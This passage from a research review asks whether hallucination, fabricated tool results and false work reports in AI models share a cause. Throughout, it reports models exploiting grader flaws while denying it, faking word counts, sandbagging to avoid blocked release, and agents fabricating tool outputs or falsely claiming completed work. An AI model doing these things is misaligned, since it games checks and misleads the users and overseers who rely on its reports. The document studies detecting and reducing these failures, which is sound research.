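| A hidden goal of pleasing the model that scored it | Least progress |

Of the five settings, the hidden-goal one is the closest to a drive to look successful. Researchers had trained the model in this setting to exploit flaws in its scoring, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to deny having that goal. Honesty training helped somewhat, making 36% of its answers honest, against 10% for prompting. Wang and colleagues warn that the model may not know its own goal well enough to describe it, in which case no honesty method could have reached 100%.

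The design addresses two common objections. Fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions or web text improved honesty much less, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing a fragile habit of lying. In the multiple-choice setting, the researchers started each response with an open bracket, which in practice forced the model to choose an answer, so it could not score better by refusing. Refusing did not help in the mathematics setting either, because only correct solutions were rewarded.

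These results show that training on confessions can make a model stop giving false answers, including false answers about facts. But the researchers chose questions that Claude answered correctly when the user seemed harmless. The model therefore knew the answers it withheld, whereas a model that invents a birthday doesn't know the date and can hide only its uncertainty. None of the five settings involved a broken tool or a report on unfinished work.

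Training on one set of examples improved behaviour in scenarios involving voters, would-be thieves and secret instructions, which gives some support to the single-cause view. But the examples were quite general, and half of them closely resembled the role-playing setting, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Training against many forms of lying can reduce them even if each has its own cause.

### Confessing to a failure and avoiding it

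OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to get honest reports from a model without changing its main answer. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user as usual. Another message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists everything its answer should have done, judges whether it did so, and mentions any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. An admission never lowers the main answer's score, so a model that earns points by cheating can earn more by admitting it.

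On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, reward exploits and scheming, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. If it had misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, about 9% of its misbehaviour would have gone unconfessed. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion about what the model had done.

One OpenAI experiment is especially relevant to the dispute over a common cause. OpenAI asked a model to write texts whose sentences had an exact number of words, and had a weaker model grade both the texts and the confessions. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not it was correct. The grader often accepted the number. In one letter, the model marked a sentence "(12)" although it did not have twelve words, then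 confessed that it had failed to keep the count. As training went on, the grader wrongly accepted the texts more often, while the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain how the same weak grader could reward both faked solutions and honest confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking then scores better. When the model is asked to confess, a lie may again have a 50% chance of fooling the grader, but an honest confession is easy to write and verify. Honesty scores better if the grader accepts it more than half the time. In the earlier inequality, *p* is 0.5 in both cases and a rejected claim loses no points, but the score for honesty is 0.1 on the task and above 0.5 in the confession.

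The model exaggerated in one kind of output and admitted it in its confessions, depending on which earned more reward. This is easier to explain if it had learned a separate behavior for each kind of output, because a fixed tendency to appear successful everywhere would have distorted the confessions too. The result also fits a model that does whatever each grader rewards, like the late version of o3, so the experiment counts only against the simplest version of the single-cause view.

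Confession training doesn't reduce the failures. If an agent has read 11 of 80 files and reports reading them all, the report is still false even if the agent corrects it in a confession, and the correction helps only someone who asks for it. Because the training covers every kind of instruction at once, it also cannot show whether learning to admit one failure leads a model to admit another. When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, the confessions improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on one. In that test, the model had deliberately answered questions wrongly because a high score would have stopped its release, and it often admitted the wrong answers without giving the reason.

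Other designs differ in whether training a model to report honestly can also affect its main answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the persona cannot change how the model behaves when the adapter is off. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used the same weights for an "honest-only" mode and for the ordinary assistant, and found that training the mode also made the assistant more honest. This is a hint that admitting misbehavior and behaving well can be linked, at least when they share weights. But the training examples came from conversations about harmful instructions and earlier lies, so the result is not evidence about factual guesses or work reports.

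### Impossible tasks and the GPT-5.6 models

OpenAI's remedy for o3 targeted the model's report directly, by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after this intervention, still misled in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete and explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4%.

This shows that the problem persisted in GPT-5.6. It is much weaker evidence that the training failed, because nobody outside OpenAI can test a version of GPT-5.6 without that training. The training helped a little if such a version would have misled in 99% of incomplete reviews, but something in the newer training made matters worse if the figure would have been 80%. The release order also doesn't show how much of the original remedy OpenAI used for GPT-5.6, or what else it had changed in the meantime.

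The other nine models in the study don't provide the missing comparison because they come from different companies and mostly ran in different software. Their published counts do suggest one possibility.

| Share of incomplete reviews | Three GPT-5.6 models | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly claimed to be complete | 48.4% | 54.6% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 45.2% | 20.5% |
| Misleading in total | 93.6% | 75.1% |

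The GPT-5.6 models made slightly fewer explicit false claims than the others but failed to mention the gap more than twice as often. Training that penalised false statements but not omissions could produce this pattern, as could many other differences between the companies.

The tasks also differ. An agent whose tools are broken has to learn to say "I could not do this". The reviews in OverclaimBench were possible, so an honest agent would have had to say "I did not do this", which admits to a choice. A model could learn the first admission thoroughly without learning the second. It might even learn to admit failure only when something blocks it, in which case its reports would not change on tasks where nothing did.

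Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough, because they think pressure to appear finished is present throughout later training. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that ordinary safety training removed misconduct learned from reward exploits when the model was tested in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent. If honesty training is limited in the same way, training a model to admit ignorance in chat might not change its work reports, even if a single disposition caused both failures.

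### Which pairs have been tested

The table shows what these studies and the earlier ones measured. Each row is a failure that researchers trained against, and each column is a failure they could have measured afterwards.

| Trained against | Factual hallucination | Fabricated tool results | False completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual hallucination | Tested many times, with clear reductions | Not tested | Not tested |
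| Fabricated tool results | Not tested | Tested, with a reduction and some loss of task reward | Not tested |
| False completion claims | Not tested | Not tested | Later models measured, but without an untrained comparison |

No study in this work directly tested any of the six pairs of different failures. *Spilling the Beans* comes closest to linking factual questions with work reports, but it trained models to admit errors and measured whether they disclosed secret aims. The preference training in *The Reasoning Trap* reduced invented tools, but the researchers did not report whether the model also guessed at facts less often. Shi and colleagues' unanswerable mathematics problems made models decline factual questions, but this result also concerns only admissions of ignorance.

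Researchers could test the link between factual hallucination and fabricated tool results with fairly little effort. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to decline questions it couldn't answer, and Kaynar and colleagues gave a Llama-3.1-8B agent tools that failed. Running the trained and untrained versions on the same tool faults would show whether learning to admit ignorance about facts reduces fabricated results. Visible errors would be the most useful faults, since even an agent willing to admit failure may not notice that a table has been truncated. If the trained version fabricated less and still finished as many jobs when the tools worked, that would be evidence that the two failures share a disposition. If it also gave up on jobs it could have finished, it would have learned only to decline more.

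## Whether the same internal representations underlie all three

If one internal mechanism causes all three failures, the same signal should appear inside the model when it states a wrong birthday, invents a database result, or falsely claims that tests passed. Researchers have looked for such signals in many kinds of falsehood, but far more often in answers to questions than in agents' reports.

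### What a probe can show

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of a network. In Llama-3.3-70B, these activations are 8,192 numbers for each word fragment. To build a probe, researchers collect activations for statements they have labelled true or false, then choose weights that make the sum high for false statements and low for true ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

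Researchers check whether two kinds of falsehood have something in common by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the other. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen false statement higher than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose a probe gives two false statements 0.9 and 0.4, and two true ones 0.6 and 0.1. The false statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A result well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score true statements higher than false ones.

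A probe's high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even have learned something that correlates with falsehood in the test set, such as unusual names or longer answers. Steering is a more direct test of whether the model uses the information, but a large change to the activations can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to truth.

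Another limitation of truth probes is that they detect whether a statement is false, not why the model made it. A model could represent all its false statements in the same way even if they came from three unrelated habits, or in three different ways even if they all came from a single drive to look successful.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between kinds of falsehood. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction (such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*), and ethical judgements.

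They also built two sets of lies. For the first, sycophantic lying, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. For the second, which they called expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. They also used older tests in which models lie to achieve a goal, including one about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly.

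In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on some of the older tests. But they almost completely failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, scoring about 0.55.

The failure on expectation-inverted lying comes partly from how that set is labelled. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth, which would be 0.72 with the labels swapped. The probe had probably learned in part to detect literal truth, which is labelled as lying in that set. The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss, because the model had abandoned an answer it gave when it was not under pressure. If one signal marked everything the model took to be false, a probe trained on facts should have detected the sycophantic answers.

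When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of falsehood together, it worked about as well on each kind as the best separately trained probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of falsehood may fail to find it. But this result doesn't show that the kinds share a mechanism. Suppose a model marks false facts only in one activation, A, and sycophantic lies only in another, B. A probe trained only on facts would use A and miss the lies. A probe trained on both could add A and B and detect both kinds, even though the two signals have nothing in common.

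Ying and colleagues then looked separately for general and specific directions. They trained a probe on all the kinds of falsehood, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions each worked on every kind. After removing these and others that several kinds shared, they could still find directions that identified one kind of falsehood but were close to chance on the rest. In another experiment, they erased whatever identified one kind of falsehood and trained new probes on what was left. These still worked on some of the other kinds but not all.

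They could predict how well a probe would transfer from how similar its direction was to that of a probe trained on the new data. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats every dimension alike and explained 56% of the variation in transfer. Most dimensions hardly vary, however, so they weighted the comparison by Σ, a matrix that records how the activations vary together in the test data. For probe directions *a* and *b*, the weighted similarity is

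*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*).

The formula explained 98% of the variation. This close fit is less surprising because the formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe works on new data when it ranks the examples much as a probe trained on them would. Using the formula to predict transfer to false test reports would therefore require first training a probe on such reports.

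### What steering changed

Ying and colleagues tested how steering Llama-3.1-8B along different directions affected its answers to 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more.

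These effects were small, and smallest on questions where the model already favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions mostly made the model more confident in answers it already had right, so this steering would prevent few hallucinations. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, in which case it would be useful for detecting falsehoods but not for controlling them. Their experiment measured only factual answers, so it can't show whether a direction that makes those answers more accurate also makes a model more honest about its work.

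They also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the pretrained versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models changed in a similar way. This training apparently moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods.

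Supporters of a single cause can cite the probes' transfer among very different kinds of truth and to lies told for a goal. The results on sycophancy favour separate causes, because the factual probes missed sycophantic lies. Such lying is probably the closest thing in the study to a drive to look good, since the model gives up its own answer to satisfy someone. But none of the datasets contains a fabricated tool result or a false completion claim. The nearest examples are the lies about insider trading and sandbagging, which the researchers encouraged.

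### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer the most direct evidence for a mechanism that affects more than factual hallucination. They asked six open models trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions that a model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. They then measured how much each neuron, or single unit in the network, contributed while the model wrote the answer. Using these measurements, they trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones with as few neurons as possible. It needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand, and they called those whose larger contributions predicted wrong answers H-neurons.

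The classifiers also worked on questions unlike the trivia, with one exception. In Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier was 74.3% accurate on biomedical questions and 96.7% accurate on questions about things that don't exist. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons scored 66.9% and 69.6%. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the classifier was only 43.1% accurate on questions about nonexistent things, which is worse than guessing.

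Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and gave the altered models four tests.

| Test | What a compliant model does |
|---|---|
| False premises | Describes the feathers of a cat |
| Misleading context | Accepts false information about Marie Curie supplied in the prompt |
| Doubt from the user | Gives up a correct answer when challenged |
| Harmful requests | Helps to make a weapon |

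Compliance generally rose on all four tests as the factor increased, though not smoothly in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it. The misleading-context test is somewhat like silent ingestion, because in both the model accepts bad information without checking it.

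Over-compliance could explain why a model invents a birthday or a tool result, since in both cases the user has asked for something the model can't supply. It explains false completion claims less well, because an agent that is asked to review 80 files, stops after 11 and claims to have read them all has done less than the user asked.

The origin of the neurons is also a problem for Greenblatt's view that poor grading during reinforcement learning is to blame. The classifiers still worked on the pretrained versions of the models, and the later training that Gao and colleagues examined changed these neurons less than most others. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucination starts in pretraining. Reinforcement learning could still strengthen a tendency from pretraining, but this experiment did not test that.

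Another difficulty is that the training examples contrasted wrong answers with right ones and included none in which the model admitted it didn't know. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise missing knowledge, but not why the model answered anyway. Only the intervention provides evidence linking the neurons to compliance.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Their classifiers also predicted wrong answers, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

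The interventions had much smaller effects. The table shows the share of correct answers with the neurons switched off, left alone or doubled in activity, and with random neurons from the same layers used as a comparison.

| Model and questions | Switched off | Unchanged | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

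Switching the neurons off made the models slightly less accurate, whereas we would expect accuracy to rise if the neurons simply caused false answers. However, the scoring counted refusals as incorrect, so accuracy could have fallen because the altered models declined more often, even if they stated fewer falsehoods. Cavus and colleagues did not repeat the four compliance tests, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the link to over-compliance.

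Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of the 22 neurons the classifier chose across three sets of questions in Gemma closely tracked neurons it had not chosen. When several neurons carry the same signal, a classifier designed to use as few as possible picks one more or less arbitrarily, so resampling the training data gave a partly different set each time. They accept that the chosen neurons predict hallucination but reject the idea that hallucination is located only in those neurons.

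Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained separate classifiers on a wider range of tasks: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and weaknesses in code. They then tested each classifier on all six. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 on the classifier's own subject and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination is not a single mechanism with one signature in the network.

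However, not all of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks measure hallucination. Misclassifying the tone of a financial sentence or missing a flaw in a program is an error, but it doesn't involve inventing a fact. Tasks with fixed answers also leave little room for a response of "I don't know." Vaddi and Vaddi showed that no small set of neurons predicts every kind of mistake, which is a weaker result than showing that different hallucinations have different causes. Their result does make it less likely that a detector trained on trivia would work on an agent's report about 80 files.

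### How a familiar name can lead to a guess

Other research traces what determines whether a model answers at all. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a substitute network that approximates the model with more interpretable parts, called features. Features often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a request for something dangerous. The researchers traced how features influence one another in the substitute, then tested the result by changing the same features in the real model.

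Claude did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When it continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", but when a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it replied that it had no definite record of him. In conversations, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and leads the model to decline. When the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this group and the model answers.

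When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known entity" features in the question about Batkin, the model hallucinated an apparently random sport. They also found a hallucination that occurred without such intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known entity" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline to answer.

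Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found directions for people and things a model knows and for those it doesn't. According to the workshop version, steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about people it knew or invent details about people it didn't.

A model can make this kind of guess without any drive to look successful. When a database query fails or an agent leaves files unread, no familiar name prompts the guess, so this part of the mechanism seems specific to factual hallucination.

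The "can't answer" features could be more general. They respond when the model says it lacks information and when it corrects a mistaken premise in the user's question. If they also respond to a missing tool, training that weakened them would make the model both guess more facts and invent more tool results. Their weakening would then underlie the habit of always answering that mathematics training may produce. Nobody has reported testing whether the features respond to a missing tool. Even if they do, they would explain few false completion claims, as would the habit.

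Lindsey and colleagues say they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Lying and not knowing

Lying when instructed to and hallucinating also look different inside a model. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, tracked the direction that separates true from false statements through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, comparing the model when told to be honest with the same model when told to lie.

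The direction separating true from false statements was almost the same under both instructions in the early layers, where the separation first appeared. The two directions began to diverge in the middle layers and were nearly opposite by the late layers. The model seems to compute the true answer first and then reverse it. The same pattern appeared when researchers told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

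Yang and colleagues used hallucination as a negative control, where no such reversal should occur. They compared questions that the model answered correctly at least eight times out of ten with questions it got wrong at least that often. On the questions it got wrong, true and false statements were less clearly separated and formed curved patterns with no single direction. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model lies by transforming something it knows, but hallucinates because it has no stable knowledge to transform.

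This counts against a single mechanism for instructed lies and factual errors, but the two were tested differently. The lying tests varied the model's instructions about the same kind of statement. The hallucination tests compared questions the model could answer correctly with questions it couldn't, and selecting questions this way would partly explain the weaker separation. The turning also appeared when the model had to describe whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't a sign of dishonesty.

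The researchers copied the activity of a few components from lying runs into honest ones. This changed both the answers and the direction, while copying the same number of random components had almost no effect. They infer that the lying and the change in direction share a cause, but not that one causes the other.

A similar pattern appeared when the model wasn't told to lie but played a role with a reason to, such as a salesperson on commission. A classifier trained on how activations moved during instructed lies labeled responses in these scenes as lies, failed responses or honest responses with 68% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. This suggests a way to sort agents' false reports. A false claim to have run the tests might show the reversal if the agent had registered that it hadn't run them. A wrong total calculated from half a sales table should not show it, because the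 agent would have had no correct total to reverse. If both predictions held, false reports alone would have at least two internal causes.

### Whether changing one trait changes others

Researchers can also extract a direction for a behaviour and see what else changes when they steer along it. *Persona vectors* are directions that represent traits such as sycophancy and can be used to monitor or change them (*Playing Devil's Advocate*, 2026). *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination, sycophancy and power seeking were among the behaviours that responded most to steering. Steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points compared with prompting. A direction can therefore strongly influence hallucination, but each behaviour could respond to its own direction.

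Experiments that change one behaviour and measure the effect on others give mixed results. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering three models to agree with users' mistakes did not make them flatter users more or change how often they agreed when users were right. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the directions for sycophancy about facts and about opinions were closely aligned in Gemma, and intervening on either one changed both behaviours. In Llama the directions were almost unrelated, and intervening on one had much less effect on the other behaviour. If two forms of sycophancy can share a direction in one model and not in another, whether the three failures share a representation may also vary between models.

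*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found much more overlap among traits related to how an agent works. Its five directions were meant to control traits including autonomy, persistence, tool use and deference to the user, but all five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less. The persistence direction changed autonomy more than twice as much as it changed persistence.

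None of the five traits was hallucination, but the result is a reason for steering experiments to include the same check on willingness to act as training experiments. If steering against false facts also made an agent invent fewer tool results, the direction might represent a shared tendency to claim success, or it might just make the model less willing to do anything.

### Probes for agents' false reports

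Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes on agents' reports. The agents did everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under conditions that pressured them to depart from the user's request or made the job harder. One agent used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Another wrote tool outputs and return numbers that no tool had produced, then reported that the returns had succeeded.

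A probe for explicit false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 false and 295 other runs by Gemini agents, but it still missed many false runs when false alarms were kept rare. It caught 18.9% of them when the threshold flagged 1% of innocent turns, and 56.8% when it flagged 2%.

The label covered false claims about actions and about results, so the probe may have detected both fabricated tool results and false completion claims, but Zhang and colleagues did not report the two separately. A more basic problem is that the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the finished transcripts. The probe therefore shows that a reader's activations contain some information about a false report, but not what the Gemini agent's own activations contained when it wrote the report.

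Other probes examine the agent's tool calls. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) used the internal states of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B to detect 86% of its hallucinated calls. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes of the middle layers also detected kinds of calling error that were not in their training data. Both papers concern wrong requests to tools, whereas a fabricated tool result is a false account of what a tool returned. The classifier in *The Reasoning Trap* detected such invented results only weakly.

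In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 families of falsehood, including misreported tool calls. These probes are the nearest thing to a general lie detector, but they target only statements the model believes to be false, which excludes honest factual errors.

No published study appears to have tested the same probe or steering direction on both factual errors and agents' false reports. A direct test would use factual questions to find the direction in a model's activations that separates guesses from admissions of ignorance. Researchers would then steer the same model along that direction, toward admitting ignorance, while it worked as an agent, first with a tool that visibly failed and then on a file review too long to finish comfortably. If the agent admitted more failed calls but still claimed to have read every file, the model would have separate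 mechanisms for answering without information and for overstating its work.
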